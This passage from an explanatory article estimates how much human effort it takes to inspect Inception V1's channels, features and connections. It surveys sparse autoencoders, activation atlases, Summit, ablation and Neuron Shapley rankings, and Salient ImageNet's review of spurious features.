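$$n \approx N \left(1 - 0.05^{1/r}\right)$$

The table shows the exact results for the module outputs of Inception V1.

| Special units among 5,488 | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Share of all units | Chance that 60 units include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 290 | 5% | 46% |
| 5 | 2,473 | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 5,214 | 95% | 1% |

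If only one unit is special, sampling barely reduces the number of units a person must inspect. Finding all five special units takes an even larger sample, about 5,430 of the 5,488 units for a 95% chance.

The sample needed to find a special unit can grow with the model, unlike the sample needed to estimate an average. If special units always make up 1% of the total, about 300 units are enough for a network of any size. But if there are always only five special units, the person has to inspect 45% of the network, whatever its size. For ViT-22B that is about 530,000 units, which would take more than four working years at one minute each.

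The calculation also assumes that people always recognize a special unit when they inspect it. If they recognize it only 80% of the time, the sample for five special units grows from 2,473 to about 3,090. For a single special unit, no sample is large enough, because even someone who inspected the whole network would find it only 80% of the time. In that case, spending longer on each unit helps more than inspecting more units.

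The purpose of the inspection therefore determines whether everything has to be seen. Olah described several aims to 80,000 Hours. The most ambitious is to understand everything inside a system well enough to be confident that it contains nothing unsafe. No sample can justify that confidence, because the dangerous part may be in the units left out. A more modest aim is to catch problems "with some probability", so that developers sometimes get a second chance before they use a system. A random half of the units serves this aim, because it has a 50% chance of including any particular unit and a 97% chance of including at least one of any five given units.

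## Whether channels are the right things to count

A random half of Inception V1's channels contains about half of what the network detects only if each channel detects one thing and nothing is detected by a combination of channels. The count of 5,488 units depends on the same assumption. At any position, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, one per channel, and a person can inspect any weighted combination of those numbers in the same way as a single channel. There are infinitely many such combinations, or directions, so counting only channels requires a justification.

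### Rotating a layer

Molnar's reason, in *Learned Features*, is an experiment in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Earlier researchers had reported no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units. If they were right, channels would be interpretable only because nearly every combination of units is, and choosing channels to list would be arbitrary.

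Bau and colleagues took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, which has 256 channels, and replaced these with 256 random combinations of them:

$$r = Q\,f(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of original activations and *Q* is a random rotation. Applying the reverse rotation recovers the original list exactly, so a network that does this before its next layer gives the same answers. The researchers measured interpretability by counting how many of the concepts that people had marked in photographs matched at least one channel. The rotation reduced this count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less.

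Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took this further in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on a different set of places and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated layer to see whether a network could learn from it. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. (Molnar describes the rotated network as a VGG trained on ImageNet, but both papers say AlexNet.)

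The result is convincing for random directions, but it is little evidence about carefully chosen ones. In a layer of 256 channels, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any particular direction is less than one in a million billion. Even if thousands of meaningful directions lay between the layer's channels, 256 random ones would almost certainly miss them all. Bau and colleagues themselves mention that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units. Molnar is right that a person can skip random directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether any others are worth inspecting.

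The comparison also shows that top-activating images can mislead. For a few concepts, such as heads, the best rotated channel's top images looked highly consistent, although the channel matched the concept less well across the whole dataset. Someone who saw only those images would have taken the head channel for a good head detector.

### Superposition

Polysemantic channels, like the one in mixed4e that responds to both cats and cars, are the main reason to look beyond channels. Olah and colleagues found a case in Inception V1 that suggests how they arise. A channel in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next module, it feeds into several channels that mostly detect dogs, rather than into a purer car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so a failure to tell them apart can't explain the mixing.

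Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves channels. A small invented example shows how it could work. Suppose channel A outputs 1 for long-haired dogs, channel B outputs 1 for short-haired dogs, and both output 1 for cars. A unit in the next layer can detect cars by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$$

which is 1 for a car and 0 for either kind of dog. Another can compute ReLU(*A* − *B*), which is 1 only for a long-haired dog. Two channels now carry three features. The scheme fails when both kinds of dog appear in the same place, since the next layer would then detect a car, but that rarely happens.

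A person who inspects channels A and B sees dogs and cars among the top images for each and calls both channels polysemantic. No channel in the layer represents cars alone, so even after inspecting every channel, the person never finds the car detector as a single item, although the next layer can use it.

In principle, a layer can use superposition to store far more features than it has channels. A layer with 528 channels, such as mixed4d, can hold only 528 perpendicular directions, but more than 100,000 if any two can have a cosine similarity of up to 0.2. Only a few can be active at once without interfering too much. Superposition means the number of channels isn't an upper limit on the number of units to inspect, but geometry doesn't determine how many of these directions a trained network uses.

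### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for finding such directions. It rewrites the list of activations *x* at one position as a sum of directions from a dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

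as small as possible, where $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten list. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes activity, so only a few directions are active at a time. Nothing in this formula rewards directions that make sense to people. Researchers hope that the features a network actually uses are also the most economical way to rewrite its activations.

Gorton applied the method to the first five layers of Inception V1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, sampling ten positions from each training photograph. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as channels. To save computation, Gorton used only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b. Based on the published layer widths, the five layers together gave 2,944 features from 544 channels.

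Curve detectors were a demanding test because they are probably the best-studied units in the network, and together they were supposed to cover every orientation. Gorton measured how the new features responded to artificial curves at many orientations. Some features closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations that no channel covered. This second group contains the missing curve detectors of the paper's title. Earlier researchers had not found them because they were examining channels.

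Other features came from channels that had been hard to interpret. Channel 44 of conv2d1, which the 2020 catalog of early channels left uncategorized, contributes to features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrasts and more complex striped patterns. Channel 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side. It appears to combine a general boundary detector with one for fur boundaries at the same orientation.

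Channel 359 of mixed3b, a less clear case, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty λ. The double-curve feature's strongest activations became weaker, and those of the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting that the researcher chooses, whereas the channels are the same for anyone who opens the same copy of the network.

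Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't try to show systematically that they are typical. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of a feature. Training a separate dictionary for each module may have the same problem, because *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers.

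### What a dictionary adds to the workload

Dictionaries ten times the size of each module output would contain 54,880 features in total, the same as the number of images in the original estimate. At ten images per feature, a person would have to inspect 548,800 images.

This is somewhat too high, because half of the textbook's ten images show the negative end of a channel's range. In a standard sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation can't fall below zero and is exactly zero on most images, so there is no meaningful set of lowest-activating images. One synthesized image and four photographs per feature would make 274,400 images, five times the total for channels. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 915 hours, nearly half a working year. At one hour per feature, it would take 27 working years.

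The factor of ten is also a choice. A dictionary with twice as many features as channels would have 10,976 features, and one with eight times as many would have 43,904. Some entries in a dictionary may never activate, which would lower the number worth inspecting. A larger dictionary could also split a feature that already makes sense into narrower ones, such as a fur boundary into one for light fur and one for dark fur. The size of the dictionary therefore can't be taken as the number of features in the network.

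### Are the features easier to read?

The extra work might be worthwhile if each feature were much easier to understand than a channel, but the evidence is mixed. In their survey of 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues used the Machine Interpretability Score to compare original layers with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and summarized the result as "no systematic difference". The features were only slightly clearer than channels in the Inception V1 layer, but the improvement was larger in the less readable ResNet-50 layer.

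The gain in ResNet-50 depended partly on how few features were active at once:

| Average number of active features | Score |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
| 35 | 0.918 |

More than half of the improvement over the channels' 0.854 was already present with 233 active features, and reducing that number below about 100 added very little. This matters because a stronger penalty usually makes the rewritten activations less accurate, which could leave a person with features that are easy to read but describe the layer less faithfully.

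The score is also poorly suited to detecting the main supposed advantage of these features, which is that they separate different meanings. It uses only images at the extremes of a unit's range, so it can give a high rating to a channel with two meanings, such as the one for snow and dogs in ResNet-50. Separating the two would make the unit easier to describe correctly but might hardly change its score.

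A 2026 experiment found a much larger difference. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues chose 100 features and 100 neurons from the vision model DINOv3 and generated four images for each. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a common concept. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90. Counting a score of 3 or 4 as a success, 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features succeeded.

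With 100 units in each group, a gap of 46 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect what a person would see. No human raters took part in this comparison, all the images were synthesized, and the researchers had developed the image generator for features of this kind. The choice of units may also have widened the gap. The features' average of 2.90 is the same as GPT-5.4's average in the paper's main study, which used 100 features that the researchers describe as "high-activation". If these are the same features, and the neurons were chosen at random, part of the gap could come from comparing strongly activating units with ordinary ones.

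These results support using features where channels are confusing more than they support replacing every channel. In the Inception V1 layer that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, replacing every channel with features would give a person much more to inspect, and the features would be almost no easier to read. Gorton's curve detectors are a reason to do it anyway, because some features don't appear in a list of channels, however easy each channel is to read.

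### Counting connections

Channels also interact, and the number of possible interactions is much larger than the number of channels. If every channel in one module can affect every channel in the next, the number of pairs between adjacent modules is

$$256 \times 480 + 480 \times 512 + \dots + 832 \times 1{,}024 = 3{,}146{,}752$$

The 5,488 channels form about 15 million pairs. Of these, 1.9 million are within the same module, where neither channel feeds into the other. Another 10 million are in non-adjacent modules, so one channel can affect the other only through the layers in between. It is therefore more useful to count only the 3.1 million pairs in adjacent modules.

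| | Channels | Tenfold dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5,488 | 54,880 |
| Pairs between adjacent modules | 3.1 million | 315 million |
| All pairs | 15 million | 1.5 billion |

A dictionary with ten times as many units has a hundred times as many pairs, though each pair should be simpler. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two channels with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

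Even a connection between two clear channels is usually more than one number. In a branch with 5×5 filters, it is a grid of 25 weights. For two curve detectors with similar orientations, Olah and colleagues found positive weights arranged along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve along a longer one. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights are negative instead. To draw these grids, they multiplied the weights of the reduce layer by those of the larger filters, ignoring the ReLU in between. Even at one second per grid, which is hardly enough to recognize a curve, looking at 3.1 million such grids would take 874 hours.

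Most of the connections probably matter very little. The curve detectors get most of their input from earlier curve and line detectors, and the rest from what Olah and colleagues call "a long tail of smaller connections". A computer can quickly sort the weights by size, so a person could inspect only the ten strongest incoming connections for each channel after mixed3a. That would be 52,320 connections, about as many as the images in the textbook estimate.

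But a small weight isn't always safe to ignore. One weight of 1 from a channel with an activation of 1 adds 1 to the next channel's input, while 400 weights of 0.01 from channels with the same activation add 4 in total. A small weight can also matter if the earlier channel activates very strongly. We can therefore justify leaving out small weights only after checking how much of each channel's input they supply on real images. Olah and colleagues did not know what many of the smaller weights into the curve detectors were for.

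### Families and duplicates

Looking beyond channels has so far only increased the count, but grouping units that do nearly the same thing reduces it. Olah and colleagues define a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves at different orientations. Their test with rotated photographs is evidence that the curve detectors belong together. Someone who accepts this evidence can study one detector closely and check the others briefly. The connections are also easier to interpret, because the weights rotate with the preferred orientation.

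With this shortcut, someone who had studied one curve detector and assumed that the rest of the family covered every other orientation would have missed the gaps between channels.

Families can also be too broad. Inception V1 has separate channels for dog heads facing left and facing right. Over three layers, the two sets of channels inhibit each other, and later channels respond to both. Grouping all these channels as "dog heads" hides this arrangement, which explains how the network comes to recognize a dog head from either side.

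Molnar's *Learned Features* gives an example of apparent duplication in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, which has 95 dog channels, 4 in layer conv4_3 and 91 in layer conv5_3. Of the 512 channels in conv5_3, 193 matched no concept, and dog channels make up 29% of the remaining 319. Treating all 95 dog channels as one item would save a person 94 inspections.

The label is too coarse to justify that. A channel counted as a dog detector if the region where it responded strongly and the region people had marked as dog overlapped by at least 4% of their combined area. Molnar's example of a dog detector, channel 750 of mixed4e in Inception V1, has an overlap of 20%. The labels also don't distinguish breeds, whereas ImageNet's categories do. Some of the 95 channels may well respond to particular kinds of ears or fur that the network needs to tell a husky from a malamute. The number of channels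 that share the label is therefore an upper limit on the duplication.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives better evidence that additional channels can be redundant. They removed the fully connected layers from an AlexNet and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 channels to 768. The wider layer detected many more distinct concepts, but widening it further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, produced no significant increase. A person inspecting the widest version would have 1,280 more channels to look at than in the 768-channel version but would find few new concepts. The experiment counted only concepts in the researchers' set of 1,197 labels, so the extra channels could still detect finer distinctions or things without a label.

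### Clustering channels automatically

Grouping channels saves no work if a person has to inspect every channel first, so the grouping has to be automatic. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early system, CNNVis, that draws each cluster of neurons as one rectangle filled with small pictures of what its members detect. CNNVis also bundles connections between the same clusters. If clusters contained ten channels on average, Inception V1's module outputs would form about 549 clusters, with about 31,000 pairs of clusters between adjacent modules.

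NeuroCartography, a system that Park, Das and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for Inception V1 according to what the channels detect. It puts channels in the same cluster if similar image regions activate them most strongly. Separately, it maps channels by how often they respond together, so a detector of dog faces appears near a detector of dog tails without being merged with it. The distinction is useful because two channels that often respond to the same photograph don't necessarily detect the same thing.

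Like the label "dog", a cluster can group channels for the faces of different breeds, and a person who looks at a few typical pictures from it won't learn how the channels differ. Using the strongest regions also has the same problem as using top images, because two channels can look alike at high activations but respond to different things at lower ones.

Polysemantic channels also complicate clustering, because a method that assigns each channel to one cluster has to put the cat-and-car channel with either the cats or the cars. *NeurFlow* (2025) avoids this by first dividing each channel's images into groups with similar content. It then clusters these groups by repeatedly merging those whose typical activations are closest. The cat-and-car channel can then belong to both a cat cluster and a car cluster. However, the method describes each cluster by the union of everything in its groups,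 so a single unrelated group broadens the description.

### Factoring the activations of one image

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, reduced the number of items by grouping channels according to how a network responds to one particular image. In mixed4d, a photograph produces 528 activations at each of 196 positions, which form a table *X* with 196 rows and 528 columns. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

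$$X \approx S\,G$$

With six groups, *G* has 6 rows and 528 columns, and each row lists how much each channel contributes to one group. *S* has 196 rows and 6 columns, and shows how active each group is at each position. Neither table contains negative numbers, so the groups cannot cancel each other out. For each group, a person sees one synthesized picture and a map of where the group is active in the photograph. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, one group might cover the dog's face and another the grass.

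The method replaces 528 channels with six pictures, and 103,488 activations with 4,344 numbers. It loses whatever the six groups can't reproduce, including any channel that responds strongly in one small spot but contributes little to the total. It also loses the difference between two channels if both are active in the same places in that photograph.

The reduction is large, but it applies to one photograph at a time. Six groups in each of nine modules make 54 groups per photograph. If every photograph gets its own groups, 102 photographs produce more groups than the network has channels in its module outputs. Factoring many photographs together avoids this, but representing them all with the same accuracy then takes more groups. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a single prediction than to cataloging a network.

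### Activation atlases

An activation atlas covers a whole dataset at once. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how to make one for a layer of Inception V1:

1. Run a million random training images through the network and record the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map, so that similar lists are close together. A program called UMAP does this.
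3. Lay a grid over the map and average all the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average.

For the last step, the method maximizes

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^n}$$

where *v* is the cell's average and *h* is the list of activations that the synthesized image produces. This is the ordinary objective for a direction, *h* · *v*, multiplied by the cosine similarity between *h* and *v* to the power *n*. The extra factor favors images that produce the right mixture of channels over images that merely activate some of them very strongly.

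A grid of 20 by 20 cells has at most 400 pictures, so the nine modules would need no more than 3,600. A person would look at fewer pictures than there are channels, and each would show a combination of channels that real photographs produce. The researchers compare channels to letters and common combinations to words, because someone who knew all 26 letters would still know little about what English can express.

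An atlas can also suggest hypotheses that people can test. When researchers compared how the network distinguishes a grey whale from a great white shark, they found a cell of the atlas that seemed to combine the shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They then tested ten such patches, for different pairs of categories, on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about two in five cases, or half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Not every comparison produced a patch that worked, but the atlas did lead them to real weaknesses in the network.

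Averaging keeps the atlas small but makes it unreliable for rare features. With a million lists and 400 cells, the average cell combines 2,500 lists, so a feature that appears in ten of them hardly affects the picture. A finer grid helps, but at 160 by 160 cells one module would need up to 25,600 pictures, more than four times the number of channels in all nine modules. The researchers warn that a poorly chosen grid can hide important features and that different map settings can produce a different result. They also tried grouping the lists with standard clustering methods, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

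The atlas also doesn't show which channels produced a picture, or how they might combine in ways absent from the sampled images. A person can't follow a feature from one atlas to the next, because each layer has its own map and similar features appear in unrelated places. Someone who wants to trace how the network builds a car from wheels and windows still has to inspect individual channels or directions and the connections between them.

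## Choosing which units a person should look at

If a computer could pick out the few hundred channels that matter, the size of the network would be much less of a problem for someone inspecting channels by hand. A good ranking would also put a single crucial unit near the top, whereas a random sample would almost certainly miss it. The difficulty is deciding what makes a unit matter. Sorting by the Machine Interpretability Score would put the most readable units first, but a readable unit may do nothing useful. Other methods rank units by how strongly they respond to a category of images, how much the network's output depends on them, or how much they differ from the rest of their layer.

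### Channels that respond strongly to a category

*Summit* selects channels of Inception V1 for one ImageNet category at a time, such as tench, a kind of fish. The program goes through the category's images and does the following for each of the nine module outputs:

1. Take each channel's highest activation anywhere in the image.
2. Divide these values by their sum, so that each channel has a share of the layer's total. Starting with the largest share, record channels until they make up 3% of the total.
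3. Count how many of the category's images led to a record for each channel.
4. For each channel, record the five channels in the previous module output that contributed most to it, and count these connections across images too.
5. Treat the channels and connections as a graph, and score the channels with Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages.
6. In each layer, keep the highest-scoring channels until they make up 7.5% of the layer's total score.

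An example shows why the program needs both kinds of count. Suppose a layer has four channels and the category has three images. A 3% limit would make no sense with so few channels, so the limit here is 80%.

| Highest activation | Hand | Scales | Water | Wheel | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Hand, scales |
| Image 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Hand, scales |
| Image 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Scales |

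In the first image, the hand channel accounts for 50% of the total and the scales channel for 25%. Adding the water channel would bring the sum to 92%, so the program stops at two channels. Over all three images, the scales channel has a count of 3 and the hand channel has a count of 2.

Now suppose that a channel in the next layer detects held fish and responds to all three images. Its strongest input is the hand channel in the first two images and the scales channel in the third, so the two connections have weights of 2 and 1. PageRank scores each channel by the share of time a walker would spend there. The walker moves along connections, preferring those with larger weights, and occasionally jumps to a channel with a high count instead. If the walker can follow connections in both directions and jumps 15% of the time, a common setting, the held-fish channel scores 49%, the hand channel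 31.5% and the scales channel 19.5%. The hand channel now ranks above the scales channel because it contributes more to the next layer, even though fewer images activated it strongly.

In the early modules, the graph for tench contains many detectors of fingers, hands and people, but none of fish or water. Detectors of fish bodies and scales first appear in mixed4d. The researchers checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. They then looked at lionfish, which people don't normally hold because of their venomous spines. The lionfish graph has no detectors of people and consists largely of detectors of textures such as stripes and quills.

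For one category, the selection saves a lot of work. The selected channels all have high scores, so they can't make up much more than 7.5% of a layer, or about 412 of the 5,488 channels. The scores are very uneven, so the actual number is probably far smaller. But each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories has its own graph. A workstation with eight graphics processors produced all 1,000 graphs in less than a day. A person who spent ten minutes on each graph would need 167 hours, nearly twice as long as it takes to look at every channel for one minute.

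A channel can also respond strongly without affecting the network's answer. The researchers found five channels that ranked highly for every category they checked, including channel 67 of mixed3a, which responds to the edge of the picture. They excluded the five by hand and recomputed all the graphs. These channels were easy to notice because they appeared in every graph, but a useless channel that responds strongly to only one category would probably stay in that category's graph.

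Comparing raw activations makes this problem worse, because some channels have higher activations than others on almost any image. Dividing each channel's activation by its average would help, but not with a channel that responds to only one tench photograph in a hundred and determines the network's answer for that photograph, because its count would still be tiny. The graphs also leave out suppression. A channel that lowers another channel's activation makes a negative contribution, so it can't be among the five largest unless fewer than five channels make a positive one.

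### Units that change the answer when removed

Ablation tests directly whether a unit affects the network's answer. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scenes. They set each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn, without changing any weights, and measured how well the network could still tell a given scene from all the others. They then removed the most important channels together.

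| Channels removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Someone who wants to know how the network recognizes ski resorts could start with these and stop at 20, since the other 492 add less than four percentage points of accuracy. The other scenes gave similar results. Removing a scene's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the ranking doesn't just reflect chance features of the test images.

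Listing 20 channels for each of 365 scenes gives 7,300 entries, but the layer has only 512 channels, so each channel appears on about 14 lists on average. Someone with a question about ski resorts can use a ranking like this to choose which channels to look at, but it doesn't reduce the work of understanding the whole layer.

A single ranking of channels by how much removing each one lowers overall accuracy would be shorter, but it would hide most of what the channels do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. More than half of the channels in the network's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one category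 by more than 10 points when removed, yet none of them changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Even accuracy on a single category is too coarse to show the effect of some units. If removing a channel makes the network wrong on one more photograph out of 200, it lowers accuracy on that category by half a percentage point, which is hard to tell from noise. A person looking for rare failures would have to compare the network's answers on individual images with and without the channel.

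Single ablations also miss redundant units. If two channels both detect snow and either one is enough for the next layer, removing just one changes nothing, so both end up at the bottom of the ranking. Testing all pairs would reveal this, but the module outputs of Inception V1 form about 15 million pairs, and each test means running the network on many images. Zhou and colleagues used fewer tests by removing the channel whose loss did the most damage, testing all the remaining ones again, and repeating. Removing five channels this way lowered accuracy on a category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while random removals had almost no effect. But this method could still miss the two snow detectors, because removing either one does no damage until the other is gone.

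Redundancy doesn't seem to be the main reason why readable units often look unimportant. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, measured how independent each unit is of the others in its layer. Readable units were highly independent, but the network's performance on new images didn't depend much on them. This fits the bed detector, which no other channel fully replaces but matters to only a few categories.

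### Sharing the credit among units

The Shapley value, from game theory, offers a more principled way to deal with units that depend on each other. It divides a group's result among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat a network's channels as the group and its accuracy as the result:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

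*N* is the set of all channels, *S* is a subset without channel *i*, and *V*(*S*) is the network's accuracy when only the channels in *S* are working. A simpler way to get the same number is to remove all the channels one by one, record how much accuracy falls when channel *i* is removed, and average that drop over all possible orders of removal.

Suppose accuracy is 1 if at least one of the two snow detectors is working and 0 otherwise. Whichever is removed second causes the whole drop, so each gets a value of ½, whereas ablating them one at a time would give both 0. If the network needs both detectors, whichever is removed first causes the drop, and each again gets ½. The values always add up to the network's total accuracy, but they don't show whether the network needs both channels or only one of them.

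Ghorbani and Zou computed the values for Inception-v3, a later and larger network than Inception V1, with 17,216 channels. There are 2 to the power of 17,216 possible subsets, so they took three shortcuts:

- They sampled random orders instead of using all of them.
- They stopped each order once the network had practically failed, which happens after about a tenth of the channels are gone. This reduced the work roughly tenfold.
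- They wanted only the top 100 channels, so they stopped measuring any channel that was clearly above or below the cutoff. On a smaller network, this required only 8.7% as many samples.

A removed channel's output was replaced with its average instead of zero, so that later layers still received a typical signal. The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines.

The network depends on a very small number of channels. Removing the top 10 reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. At one minute each, a person could inspect these 30 channels in half an hour, but would learn little about how the network recognizes particular objects. Many of them are in early layers and distinguish white from black or vertical stripes from smooth surfaces. Some later ones respond to how colorful or crowded a picture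 is.

To find channels for one category, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of channels that contribute most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest by their effect on that category. A top channel for zebras responds to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, presumably because the photographs often show someone lifting the weight. The rankings used only 25 images per category, so the lower ranks are probably unreliable.

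The Shapley value gives redundant channels much less credit in a real network than in the snow example. Inception-v3 stops working after roughly 1,500 channels are removed, so a channel can earn credit only if it is among the first 9% removed. A channel without a duplicate meets this condition in 9% of orders. A channel with one duplicate earns credit only if the duplicate was removed even earlier, which happens in about 0.4% of orders. It therefore gets about a twentieth of the credit that a sole detector would get, instead of half, and would rank far below it. In a sample of 3,000 random orders, removing the channel would have a visible effect in only about 11.

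### How the rankings compare

Ghorbani and Zou compared their ranking with conductance, which uses gradients to estimate how much of the network's output flows through each unit. A ranking is better if removing fewer of its top units does more damage to the network.

| | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Channels removed before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 | 20% | 64% |
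| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Computing time on 100 machines | 21 hours | 19 hours |

This test favors the Shapley value, which is an average of the damage done by removing units. The overall Shapley ranking also used 25,000 images, compared with 100 for conductance. The carousel result is better evidence because both methods used the same number of images.

For four categories, including carousels and zebras, the Shapley ranking also did better than three simpler rankings, which used the size of a channel's weights, the strength of its response, or the damage from removing it alone. The comparison with response strength suggests that a strongly responding channel often matters less than its activation implies. This is the closest test here of the idea behind *Summit*, but the evidence is indirect because *Summit* also takes connections into account.

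Zhou and colleagues asked which properties predict the damage from removing a single channel. One was class selectivity, which compares a channel's average activation on its favorite category, $\bar{x}_k$, with its average on all other categories, $\bar{x}_{-k}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\bar{x}_k - \bar{x}_{-k}}{\bar{x}_k + \bar{x}_{-k}}$$

Selectivity is 1 if a channel responds to only one category and 0 if it responds equally to all. Removing highly selective channels did more damage to their most affected category but less to overall accuracy. Channels that closely matched a concept labeled by people showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Choosing channels for their effect on a single category would therefore produce nearly the opposite list from choosing them for their effect on overall accuracy. Only the total size of a channel's weights predicted both kinds of damage. It is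 also the easiest property to compute because it requires no images, so it could be a reasonable first filter, although the Shapley ranking is more precise.

The ranking changes again if the concern is security. Ghorbani and Zou made tiny changes to images that caused Inception-v3 to give a wrong answer of their choosing, and ranked channels by how much they helped these attacks succeed. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy, so someone who inspected the channels most important for accuracy would miss many of the vulnerable ones. Removing the 16 channels that helped the attacks most reduced the attacks' success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by seven points. The modified network was still vulnerable to new attacks designed for it, so evidently other channels, which the original attack ranking did not flag, can serve an attacker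 just as well.

### Reviewing only the top features for each category

Most of these studies use a ranking to decide what to remove, but Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used one to choose what people should look at. They wanted to find spurious features, which often appear with an object but aren't part of it, such as fingers in photographs of band-aids.

They started with the last layer before the class outputs in a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to be easier to read. This layer has 2,048 units, and the score for a category is a weighted sum of their values. The importance of unit *j* for category *i* is

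$$\text{importance}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \times w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the unit's average value on images that the network assigns to the category and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the category's average score, so each one is exactly what the unit contributes on average.

Workers reviewed the five most important units for each of 232 categories, or 1,160 unit-category pairs. For each pair, they saw the five images in the category that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. That makes 15 pictures per pair and 17,400 in total, less than a third of the textbook estimate for Inception V1. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority called 160 pairs spurious, across 93 categories. For space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, they called all five units spurious.

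Five images were usually enough to describe what a unit responds to within a category. Singla and Feizi took each category's 65 images with the highest activations of a spurious unit, and asked new workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. In 152 of 160 cases, most workers agreed that the unit was responding to the same thing in both groups. The check covers only about the top 5% of a category's images, so the unit could still respond to something else at lower activations.

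The spurious features also affected a network that had not been used in the selection. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, whereas adding noise to parts of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

Stopping at five units per category was probably too early. The workers found more spurious units among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, and nothing suggests that the number falls at sixth place. Singla and Feizi say that a thorough search may need to go further. They reviewed about 0.24% of the possible pairs of these categories and the layer's units. Their rate of 14% spurious pairs cannot be applied to all of ImageNet, because they chose categories on which several networks were especially accurate or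 inaccurate.

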